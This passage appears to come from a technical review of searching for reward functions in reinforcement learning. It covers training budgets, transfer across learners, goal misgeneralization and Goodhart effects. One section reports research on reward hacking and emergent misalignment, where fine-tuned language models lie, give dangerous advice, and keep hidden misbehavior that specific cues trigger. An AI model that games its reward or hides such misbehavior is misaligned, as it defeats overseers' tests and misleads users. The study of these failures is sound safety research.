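A designer can also score each reward at several budgets and combine the results, but the outcome can then depend on how they are combined. In the same model, with budgets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, the bait agent earns 3,400 points in total and the fishing agent about 3,790. If the designer instead divides each result by the best result at that budget, so that long runs don't dominate, the bait agent averages 90% and the fishing agent 66%. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each budget,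 which depends on how long the agent will be in use.

Testing at several budgets can also give false confidence. From about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, Sorg's searches favored worms and penalized fish at more than a dozen budgets in a row, and then the ranking reversed at the next one. A designer might reasonably have stopped checking before then. The runner-up's total would have been a better guide. In the model, the fishing agent's total rises from 37% of the bait agent's at 15,000 steps to 97% at 25,000, a clear sign that the ranking is about to reverse.

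### Giving the reward the remaining time

A reward could also take the time remaining as an input, so that it favors worms in a short life and fish in a long one. A designer who changed the length of training would then only have to change that input. Zheng and colleagues' reward network already takes the agent's whole history, so it can infer how much time has passed. But every life in a given world had the same number of episodes, so the search did not train the network for longer ones. The results of Jackson and colleagues suggest that the outer loop should vary the length of life during the search and score complete lives.

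This remedy depends on the designer knowing the length of training in advance. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would keep learning from experience indefinitely, so their training has no fixed length. They would rely on continued correction of the reward, but a correction can use only what the agent has done. An agent that has settled in the worm corner almost never carries a worm as far as the fish, so an outer loop with data from only this agent would get almost no evidence that fishing is worthwhile. A policy-preserving reward has an advantage for agents that learn indefinitely, since its optimal policy doesn't depend on the length of training.

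### An experiment that would decide the point

Fish-or-Bait shows that a reward can outperform its alternatives at one budget and underperform them at twice that budget, but its design makes this likely, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises. In a better test, researchers would choose a varied set of tasks before seeing any results, including several in which a more rewarding behavior takes much longer to learn. They would search for a reward at a budget of $T$ steps, freeze it, and train new agents on it for $T$, $2T$, $5T$ and $20T$ steps. They would also train agents for the same numbers of steps on the true reward and on the best potential-based reward from a search of the same size. A new search at each longer budget would show how much return is lost by keeping the frozen reward.

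If the score at $T$ is a good safeguard, agents trained on the frozen reward should match or beat agents trained on the true reward at $20T$ in nearly every task. If they do worse, the researchers would have to find out why, because an agent's performance can decline during long training even when its reward is sound. In worlds small enough for value iteration, they could compute the frozen reward's optimal policy and check whether the agent was moving toward it. A decline toward a bad optimal policy would be evidence against the reward, while a decline away from a good one would suggest a problem with the learning algorithm.

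## Whether a reward chosen with one learner works with another

Developers often change an agent's algorithm, learning rate or discount after they have settled on its reward, so the reward's score comes from a learner they no longer use. The two main studies of such changes seem to disagree. Booth and colleagues found that different learners rank the same rewards in almost unrelated orders. Zheng and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, found that a reward learned with one kind of agent also helped another kind, and that it still worked after a change that ruined a transferred policy.

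### What it means to overfit a reward

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits if it beats a rival model on the training examples but loses to it on a wider set. Booth and colleagues apply this idea to rewards. In place of training examples they have learning contexts, each consisting of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let $V_D(r)$ be the average true return of agents that train on reward $r$ in contexts drawn from $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a smaller set of contexts $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

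$$V_{D_1}(r_1) > V_{D_1}(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad V_D(r_1) < V_D(r_2).$$

The definition sets no minimum size for either gap. If a search returns the best reward for one learner, and some other reward does slightly better on average across learners, the returned reward counts as overfit. Nearly every reward found with one learner would probably qualify. How much true return the reward loses with the new learner, and whether training on it still beats training on the true reward, matter more to a designer.

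### How far the rankings agree

For their largest experiment, Booth and colleagues built Hungry-Thirsty rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped those that plainly favored standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps and ranked the rewards by true return summed over training. They repeated this with other discount factors and with a different learning rate.

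They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of rewards and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With $n$ rewards, $n_s$ pairs in the same order and $n_o$ in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{n_s - n_o}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If one learner ranks three rewards X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, Z, Y, they order two of the three pairs the same way, so τ is 1/3. Booth and colleagues used a version that adjusts for ties. The last column shows the share of pairs in the same order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$ if ties are ignored.

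| Learners compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
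| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

DDQN is Q-learning with neural networks in place of the table. A2C and PPO both adjust a policy network directly, using a second network that estimates future reward, so it makes sense that these two agree most.

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the same order, so a reward's rank with one learner gives almost no information about its rank with another. Some of the disagreement may be noise. If agents learn next to nothing from hundreds of rewards, luck decides the order of those rewards, and that order will differ from run to run. Comparing two runs of the same learner would show how high τ could go, but the published table doesn't include that comparison. A low τ over the whole list also reveals little about the top few rewards, which are the only ones a search would return.

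Booth and colleagues checked the extremes more carefully, including a reward that gave −1 in every state except the one without hunger or thirst, which earned 0.1. Across 1,000 further runs, the 90% bounds on its average true return were 4,965 to 20,234 at a discount of 0.99, and 86,653 to 101,922 at 0.8. The discount probably matters here because a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −100 at a discount of 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, and a table that starts near zero needs about twenty times as long to settle at −100. The best reward for one setting also beat the top three from another by a statistically significant margin in 16 of 18 comparisons.

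### Changing the algorithm

A deep learning agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, so Booth and colleagues compared the algorithms on only 107 rewards. These were rewards that participants in their study had tried and that had the right optimal policy in the easier layouts. The researchers trained ten agents with each algorithm on every reward for 5,000 episodes, or a million steps.

Agents trained on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] (in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither) averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The reward gives 0.2 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so an A2C agent that found the water first may have stayed there. Booth and colleagues picked this pair because the gap was so large, and gaps picked that way tend to shrink when the experiment is repeated. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a ninefold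 difference. The optimal policy was the same in both cases, so a valid reward can work with one learner and fail with another.

The paper's most important result for the "never worse" guarantee gets little attention. The true reward was the best of the 107 rewards with PPO and A2C, but not with DDQN or Q-learning. A designer who searched these rewards with DDQN and then switched to PPO would therefore have done better to keep the true reward. The guarantee fails when the learner changes, in the same small world where Singh and colleagues first showed the benefits of the search.

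A likely reason is that the small hunger penalty gets a new Q-learning agent to explore by changing the entries in its table. PPO and A2C choose actions from a policy network that has no such entries, so the penalty can't help them in this way.

### Experts and their final choices

Booth and colleagues also tested whether the human participants had overfit in choosing a reward. They took the 22 who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, then retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfit if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit. One participant gave up a reward that earned 138,092 with DDQN and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which earned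 1,031.

The test is looser than the formal definition. It doesn't use the algorithm and settings the participant chose, so it doesn't establish that the final reward was better with them. The threshold is also only 2% of the million steps in a run. A participant with four rewards had nine chances to fail the test, since each of the three earlier rewards could beat the final one with any of three algorithms. So the 68% is good evidence that experts often discard a reward that would work better with another learner, but it probably overstates how many of them tuned a reward to their own learner.

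### The reward that carried over

Zheng and colleagues ran their transfer tests in the world where objects A, B and C have hidden values that change from one life to the next. The room has 25 squares, an episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 10 steps, and a life lasts 50 episodes. The reward network learned from actor-critic agents, the family that includes A2C. It trained for 200,000 updates on 64 lives at a time, each with a random starting policy and new object values. This comes to roughly half a million lives by the settings they list.

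They then trained new agents on the finished reward after changing one thing at a time:

- They reversed the moves, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down.
- They added four diagonal moves that no agent had used during the search.
- They replaced the actor-critic algorithm with Q-learning.

The reward helped the new agents in all three cases, and Q-learning agents did better with it than with the true reward. Zheng and colleagues published learning curves but no table of scores, so any loss from changing agents is hard to measure.

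The comparison methods were MAML and RL², which transfer a policy instead of a reward. MAML finds a starting policy that adapts after a few updates, and RL² trains a network with memory that adjusts its behavior based on the agent's whole life so far. When nothing changed, RL² beat the learned reward because its agent already knew how to move around. Agents trained on the reward had to learn this from scratch, though they eventually reached a similar level. With reversed moves, both MAML and RL² did poorly. Neither can be used with extra moves or a different learning algorithm, so those two tests had no competing method.

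Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a reward captures what to do and a policy captures how to do it. Their network rewards the agent for the state it reaches, and object A is worth reaching whichever button moves the agent toward it. This explains the reversed moves convincingly but the change of algorithm less completely, because Booth's rewards are also given for states and still ranked differently with each algorithm.

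### Why both results can be true

The studies measured success differently. Suppose a designer has three rewards and two learners, with these invented scores:

| Reward | Learner A | Learner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Y | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| True reward | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A reward can fall hundreds of places in a ranking when the learner changes and still be well worth using. For example, a search with learner A might select reward X. If another reward, Y, scores lower than X with A but higher on average across learners, X is overfit by Booth's definition. But if learner B scores three times as high when trained on X as when trained on the true reward, Zheng and colleagues would count that as successful transfer.

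That explains only part of the disagreement, since the true reward came first in Booth's tests with PPO and A2C. The form of the reward probably explains more. Booth's four numbers never change during training, so they can't respond to a learner that explores too little. Zheng and colleagues' network reads the agent's whole history. If a new learner is slow to try object C, the network can keep rewarding it for going there, and stop once the agent knows what C is worth. In their experiments, a version of the network that received only the current step did much worse, although they didn't test whether it also transferred less well.

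The outer loop may also have helped, because a reward that depends on one agent's quirks is unlikely to do well across half a million lives with random policies and random object values. Still, all those agents used the same algorithm and settings, so variety in tasks and starting points may be enough to produce some robustness to the algorithm. The task is also easy for any learner, since the agent can reach an object in a few steps and the difficulty is in choosing among three. One switch from actor-critic to Q-learning in a room of 25 squares is weak evidence that learned rewards generally carry over to other learners. Booth and colleagues tested more learners but, as they acknowledge, also in a single small world.

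### Evidence since then

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, came closest to repeating Booth's work on settings. They trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft, varying one learner setting and one reward weight together, with 100 values of each and ten runs per combination. The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the learner's settings, the best weights for speed depended on them weakly, and the best weight for tilting hardly at all. Some ranges of the reward weights gave bad results at every setting. Part of what makes a reward good or bad therefore seems not to depend on the learner's settings. One would not expect this from the near-zero correlations in Booth's table.

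They also compared tuning the reward, the learner, or both. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot that should travel as far as possible, the median distances were:

| What they tuned | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard settings) | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward only | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Learner only | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

SAC, or Soft Actor-Critic, also encourages the agent to act unpredictably, so multiplying every reward by ten changes how much it explores without changing the reward's optimal policy. Tuning the reward and the learner's settings together gave the best results in Dierkes and colleagues' experiments, and Booth and colleagues also recommend it. This is good advice for a designer who will keep the same learner, but it fits the reward more closely to that learner and so doesn't protect a designer who later replaces it. Dierkes and colleagues did not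 test a reward tuned with PPO on SAC.

Other recent results are mixed. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write extra reward functions and extra inputs for the agent, and used the TD3 algorithm to choose among them. The chosen functions also improved results with PPO and SAC, but the agents kept the true reward and received the new inputs as well, so the gain can't be attributed to the new reward alone. *LERO* (2025) studied teams of agents and found that, on a task called Spread, a reward from a language model improved the MAPPO algorithm by 33.3% but may have conflicted with the way another algorithm, VDN, divides credit among teammates.

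*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers rewards from demonstrations of good behavior and then uses them in altered environments. Rewards inferred with PPO worked well for SAC agents, which nearly matched SAC agents trained on the true reward. Rewards inferred with SAC worked badly for both PPO and SAC agents. This evidence is indirect because no outer loop scored the rewards by true return. But it suggests that some learners may be better than others for finding a reward that transfers, which neither Booth nor Zheng tested.

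Two other studies of rewards found by search did not change the learner. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis) carried rewards over to new tasks but used the same planning method throughout. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used one PPO configuration.

### A policy-preserving reward and a new discount

Potential-based shaping should hold up better, since the proof doesn't mention the algorithm. It does mention the discount, though. Suppose a designer builds the addition for a discount $\gamma_1$ and later uses a learner with discount $\gamma_2$. The addition splits into two parts:

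$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The expression in brackets is a proper shaping term for the new learner. The remainder is an ordinary bonus for being in states with high potential, and it doesn't cancel.

For example, the Hungry-Thirsty addition uses a potential of 0.5 for not being thirsty and was computed for a discount of 0.99. For a learner with a discount of 0.5, the remainder adds 0.245 for every step without thirst. If the food is nine moves from the water, discounting reduces the value of a meal to 0.2% ($0.5^9$) for a learner at the water, so a perfect learner would stay there and drink forever. With the true reward alone, the same learner would still go and eat. The designer can avoid this by keeping the potential and recomputing the addition for each new discount, which needs no extra training.

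A reward stored as a plain table or network doesn't offer this option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if a method for inferring rewards from behavior can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to work at another discount factor, even a close one.

### Scoring with several learners

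The obvious remedy is to include several learners in the score. If $Q$ is a distribution over learners, the search becomes

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[F(h)\big], \qquad h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle_{T}.$$

The guarantee then applies to the average over $Q$, not to each learner. With DDQN and A2C equally likely, Booth's extreme reward averages 116,081 in the original runs. It would score higher than a reward that yielded 100,000 with both learners, even though A2C earns almost nothing with it.

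A designer who cares about every learner can instead choose the reward whose worst result, relative to the true reward, is best:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \min_{A} \big[V_A(r) - V_A(r_F)\big],$$

where $V_A(r)$ is the score of reward $r$ with learner $A$. The true reward $r_F$ scores exactly zero on this measure, so the winner can't score below zero, and it does at least as well as the true reward with every learner in the set. The price can be high. If the set included PPO or A2C, this rule would pick the true reward from Booth's 107, because every other reward did worse with those two. The agent would get no help from the search at all.

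Compute is the next obstacle. Scoring all 5,196 rewards with ten agents for each of the three deep learning algorithms would take 155,880 training runs. At 3 to 11 minutes each, they would take between 11 months and a little over three years on one machine, even though the world has only 36 squares. Metoyer used 1,440 runs to search 240 candidates and 120 more to retest the six finalists. Using four learners throughout would raise the total from 1,560 to 6,240 runs. Using four learners only for the finalists would raise it to 1,920, but a reward that does moderately well with all four might not become a finalist. In a gradient search, a designer could draw a new learner for each life with little extra compute, although the updates would be noisier and the program would have to trace the reward's effect through each learner's update rule.

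A set of learners can't include those that developers will invent later, and these matter most, because people usually replace an agent with a better one. If $Q$ contains both the forgetful agent from the Foraging maze and one with a good memory, there may be no single reward that suits both. Designers therefore have a reason to move back toward the true reward as learners improve, and to run both rewards whenever the learner changes.

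### Putting both measures in one experiment

Researchers could settle most of the disagreement by giving both kinds of reward the same tasks and learners. They would search for a four-number reward and for a network that reads the agent's history, once with a single learner and once with several. Then they would freeze all four results and train new agents on them with algorithms, discounts and learning rates that the searches never used. For each new learner $B$, they would also search for a reward $r_B$ made for it. If $r_A$ is the frozen reward, the share of the possible gain that it keeps is

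$$K = \frac{V_B(r_A) - V_B(r_F)}{V_B(r_B) - V_B(r_F)}.$$

A value of 1 means the reward transferred to $B$ without loss, 0 means it is no better than the true reward, and a negative value means the designer should have used the true reward. Where the true reward is the best for $B$, the denominator is zero, so the researchers would report the loss in points. Repeating each ranking with the same learner would show how much of the low correlation is due to noise.

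If the network kept most of its gain with new learners after a search with one learner, and the four numbers didn't, the form of the reward would explain why Zheng's result looks so much better than Booth's. If both kept their gain only after a search with several learners, the scoring would matter more than the form. The new learners should include at least one that is clearly more capable than any used in the search. Frequent negative values with such learners would be a serious objection to treating the score as a safeguard, even if the reward carried over well among learners of similar ability.

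## What a learner trained on a learned reward does in new situations

Testing claim (c), that an agent trained on the reward will still pursue the designer's goal somewhere new, requires changing the world, because changing only the learner still tests the reward in the worlds where the search scored it. Most of the evidence comes from agents trained on a correct, hand-written reward, and it shows how much can go wrong even before a search over rewards adds any error.

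### Wrong goals from a correct reward

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

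In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random fails in a different, usually less harmful way. Langosco and colleagues produced goal misgeneralization in three more games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In the third game, agents earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

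A further test on CoinRun shows that an agent can learn something quite different from what it is rewarded for. The agents were rewarded for getting the coin. Each had an actor network that chose actions and a critic network that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the wall at the end passable. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor had learned to run right and ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

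Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same problem in other settings. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can collect shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields they no longer needed and collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

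In another experiment, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent received its own reward as an input and lost points at one sphere after another, but it kept following the new partner and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

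These early experiments show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. They also found it easy to fix in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

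Later work has made the failure easier to measure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava. A designer who looked only at the true return might see partial success and conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin but doing it badly.

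### When only a few scored worlds tell two goals apart

If a little variety fixes CoinRun, a search could include some variety in its scored worlds. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how much is enough in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training worlds separates the true goal from some proxy, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as the best agent in the other worlds and scores at most 1 lower in each world that separates the two goals, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training only gets within ε of the best average, it can end with this agent when α is no larger than ε.

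The separating worlds may be common after release. If they make up a fraction β of the new worlds and the agent loses more than $C$ in each, it loses more than $\beta C$ on average. For example, with the invented values α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and $C$ = 0.8, an agent within 1% of the maximum in training loses more than 72% on average after release.

The outer loop's score is also an average, so the same reasoning applies to a search over rewards. If 1 in 100 scored worlds separates a key from the goal, a reward that makes agents chase the key loses at most 1% of the maximum score. If it also speeds up learning enough to gain 2% in the other worlds, the search will prefer it. Sampling makes this worse, because a candidate reward scored on 200 random worlds has a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) of never being tested on one that separates the key from the goal.

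Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a fixed mix of levels in three grid worlds. In two of them, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. They then tried methods that give the agent more of the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. For example, if the goal is to reach the cheese, an agent that always heads for the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels. In one of the two worlds that had needed about 10%, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the true goal with only 1% distinguishing levels.

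A designer could score rewards in a similar way:

$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_{E} \big[V^{*}_E - V_E(r)\big],$$

where $V^{*}_E$ is the best true return possible in world $E$ and $V_E(r)$ is what an agent trained on $r$ earns there. This would stop a reward from hiding a bad result behind many good ones. But someone has to know or estimate $V^{*}_E$. In the world with keys and chests, one regret-based method estimated it from the best return so far and did worse than plain random sampling. The worlds that matter must also be available for scoring. A separating world that nobody thought of and the program cannot generate doesn't enter the maximum.

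### When the reward changes during training

Some methods that learn a reward adjust a single agent's reward as it learns, and Silver and Sutton want to continue such corrections after release. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of an earlier goal after such a change. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of one color and shape, such as a red cross. Most then trained for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. They tested 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The objects included one color and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

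The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to give each object a rating like a chess player's, and these ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for colors and shapes that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new one much less, than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

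Correcting the reward therefore may not correct the agent. The outer loop might lower the reward for the key to zero after a million steps, and the agent could go on preferring keys wherever that preference no longer lowers its reward in training. Fresh agents trained on the final reward avoid this problem, which is a good reason to score them. But the mazes are simple, and Brown and Young changed the goal abruptly, while an outer loop usually changes the reward in small steps.

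Their results also show how hard it is to predict which feature an agent will learn to use. Their agents relied more on shape than on color, whereas the agents in the yellow-line maze relied on color.

### Two failures that look the same from outside

In all these experiments the reward was correct, so only the agent could generalize wrongly. When a search produces the reward, the learned reward can generalize wrongly too, and agents that train on it alone, as Zheng and colleagues' did, have no true reward to correct them.

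Suppose an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal behind a door, and the true reward is 1 for reaching it, which ends the episode. In every scored world, the door is locked and the key is nearby, on the way to the goal. In the new world, the door is open, the goal is 5 steps to the right, and the key is 12 steps to the left. An agent that fetches the key first doesn't have enough steps left to reach the goal.

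Consider two learned rewards. One gives 1 point for the goal and nothing for the key. The other gives 10 for the key and 1 for the goal. Agents trained on either of them earn the full true return in the scored worlds, because the only way to the goal is with the key. An agent may have learned to fetch the key first and then go to the goal, or to go to the goal and pick up the key on the way. In the new world, the four combinations give different results:

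| Learned reward | What the agent does | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, key 0 | Goes to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Goal 1, key 0 | Goes to the key | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 1, key 10 | Goes to the key | 10 | 0 |
| Goal 1, key 10 | Goes to the goal | 1 | 1 |

The agents in the second and third rows behave the same way and earn the same true return, but for different reasons. In the second row, the learned reward is right but the agent has misgeneralized, as in CoinRun. In the third, the agent maximizes its learned reward, but that reward is wrong. The learned return distinguishes the two cases because the agent in the second row earns less learned return than it could have.

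The two failures need opposite treatment. If the agent in the second row keeps training on its reward in the new world, it finds that the key earns nothing and should eventually go to the goal. Further training only reinforces the third-row agent's choice. In the fourth row, the two faults cancel and the designer sees a perfect result, but more training would spoil it because the agent would eventually find the key and switch to it.

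When the learned reward is a neural network, it may also give an arbitrary value to an input it has never received. An open door with no key in hand never occurred in the scored worlds, so the search did not determine the network's output there. If the network happens to output 2 points per step, an agent that keeps learning could earn more than 30 points by standing in the doorway until the episode ends.

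Shah and colleagues give a similar example in which the reward alone is at fault. An assistant infers what a traveler wants from her past bookings. Her real preferences are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. In both past bookings, she chose the only nonstop flight on the list, so almost any reward with a large enough penalty for stops explains her choices. The assistant happens to infer +1 for cost, −5 for a stop and +2 for night, which fits both bookings. Given the choice between a nonstop daytime flight that costs 3 and a nonstop night flight that costs 9, it correctly maximizes this reward by booking the night flight. She would rate that flight at −12 and the daytime flight at −3.

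The rewards that Zheng and colleagues found contain assumptions of this kind. In one of their worlds, each life has a single hidden goal in one of several rooms. The learned reward encourages the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and then to keep returning to it. This is ideal with only one goal, but if a new world had a second, better one, an agent trained on this reward would probably never look for it. In the world with objects A, B and C, the reward steers agents away from B because B was never worth having. If B became the best object, agents would have little reason to try it.

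Their reward network has one protection that the agents in CoinRun lacked, which is that it receives the history of true rewards and can change its output when an object turns out to be worth more than usual. But the search trained that response only on the range of values it sampled, so a large reward from B would be as far outside the network's training as the open door.

### What spreads in language models

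Language models generalize differently, in that training on one narrow behavior changes how they act in unrelated situations. A central worry is reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that recent evidence suggests this behavior generalizes widely.

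The best-known case of such spreading came from training on examples instead of rewards. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to test whether three proposed remedies remove the effect or only hide it.

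The first remedy is to mix the bad training examples with good ones. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When the questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding tasks, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mix. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

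The second remedy is to fine-tune the model on good examples after the bad ones. Even after 10,000 good examples, models that did well on the standard questions still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code.

The third remedy, known as inoculation prompting, is to state in the training prompts that the bad behavior is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on these coding tasks. The idea is that a model is less likely to become generally malicious if it has permission for the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, note that Anthropic has used this method in the reinforcement learning of its production models. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model could remain misaligned in particular contexts after further training on human feedback.

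In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompting prevented misbehavior on ordinary prompts. But the permission given in training then triggered the misbehavior, as did harmless prompts of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they probably would in Anthropic's training.

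Framing thus helps by changing what a model learns from the same bad behavior, and Dubiński and colleagues consider all three remedies potentially useful. But an outer loop that scored these models on the standard questions would have rated many of them nearly perfect, even though a small change of wording brought out the misbehavior. This evidence bears on learned rewards only indirectly, because the models learned from examples instead of a reward, and nobody had searched for the training signal by its effect on true return.

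### Testing a learned reward directly

No known experiment directly tests whether a reward found by scoring true return leads to goal misgeneralization. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) comes closest. It used reinforcement learning to train a reward network, treating each reward as an action, so that a simulated robot arm would learn a task within 4,000 steps. When the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in the positions of objects, the reward worked just as well, and better than a detailed hand-written reward. When the network was trained on ten kinds of task and tested on five others, such as pulling a lever, success was considerably lower, though the reward still helped.

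Pappalardo and colleagues measured only whether the arm succeeded. An arm that fails to pull the lever may be competently doing something else, or it may not have learned anything. The new tasks may also be harder, and in that test the researchers compared the learned reward only with another learned training signal, not with a group trained on the true reward.

Zheng and colleagues' Key-Box world would suit a better test, because the key itself has a true reward of 0. Their own transfer tests kept the goal the same. The experiment could go as follows:

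1. Search for a reward with the boxes always locked. Hold back a second version of the world in which the boxes are open, the key is far away and there isn't time to visit both.
2. Freeze the reward and train new agents on it in the locked world. Train a second group on the true reward plus a potential for holding the key, since agents with the true reward alone never learned to open a box.
3. Freeze all the agents and move them to the open world. Record the true return, the learned return and whether each agent goes first to the key or to a box.
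4. Train further agents from scratch in the open world, half on the frozen reward and half on the true one.
5. Repeat everything with the open version making up 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the scored worlds.

If both groups in the third step go to the key equally often, the learned reward has not worsened a problem that also occurs with a correct reward. The fourth step tests the learned reward by itself, because its agents have no habits from the locked world. If they still go to the key after long training while the agents trained on the true reward go to the boxes, the learned reward is at fault. To rule out that the agents from the third step lost the ability to reach the boxes, the researchers could briefly train them on the true reward. An agent that recovers quickly was able to reach the boxes all along. This check is close to the test of capability that Shah and colleagues propose.

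The researchers should also run the fourth step without the history of true rewards in the network's input. If agents go to the boxes only when the network has that history, the protection depends on somebody still measuring the true return in the new world, which may not happen after release.

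## How selecting hard on the outer score can mislead

Scoring rewards with longer training budgets, more learners or more worlds brings the outer score closer to what the designer cares about, but the search still keeps whichever reward scores highest. When people or programs select hard on a measure, it often stops tracking what it was meant to represent, which researchers call a Goodhart effect after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a search over rewards, this can happen because the winning reward scored well by chance, because the score measures the wrong thing, or because the agent raises the score without doing the task.

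### Lucky scores

Suppose a designer searches 1,000 rewards that are all equally good. An agent trained on any of them earns 100 points on average, and single runs scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20. The designer trains ten agents on each reward and averages their results. Each average has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$ points. On a bell curve, about one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.1 standard errors above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 values lies 3.24 above it on average. The winning reward therefore scores about

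$$100 + 3.24 \times 6.3 \approx 120.5,$$

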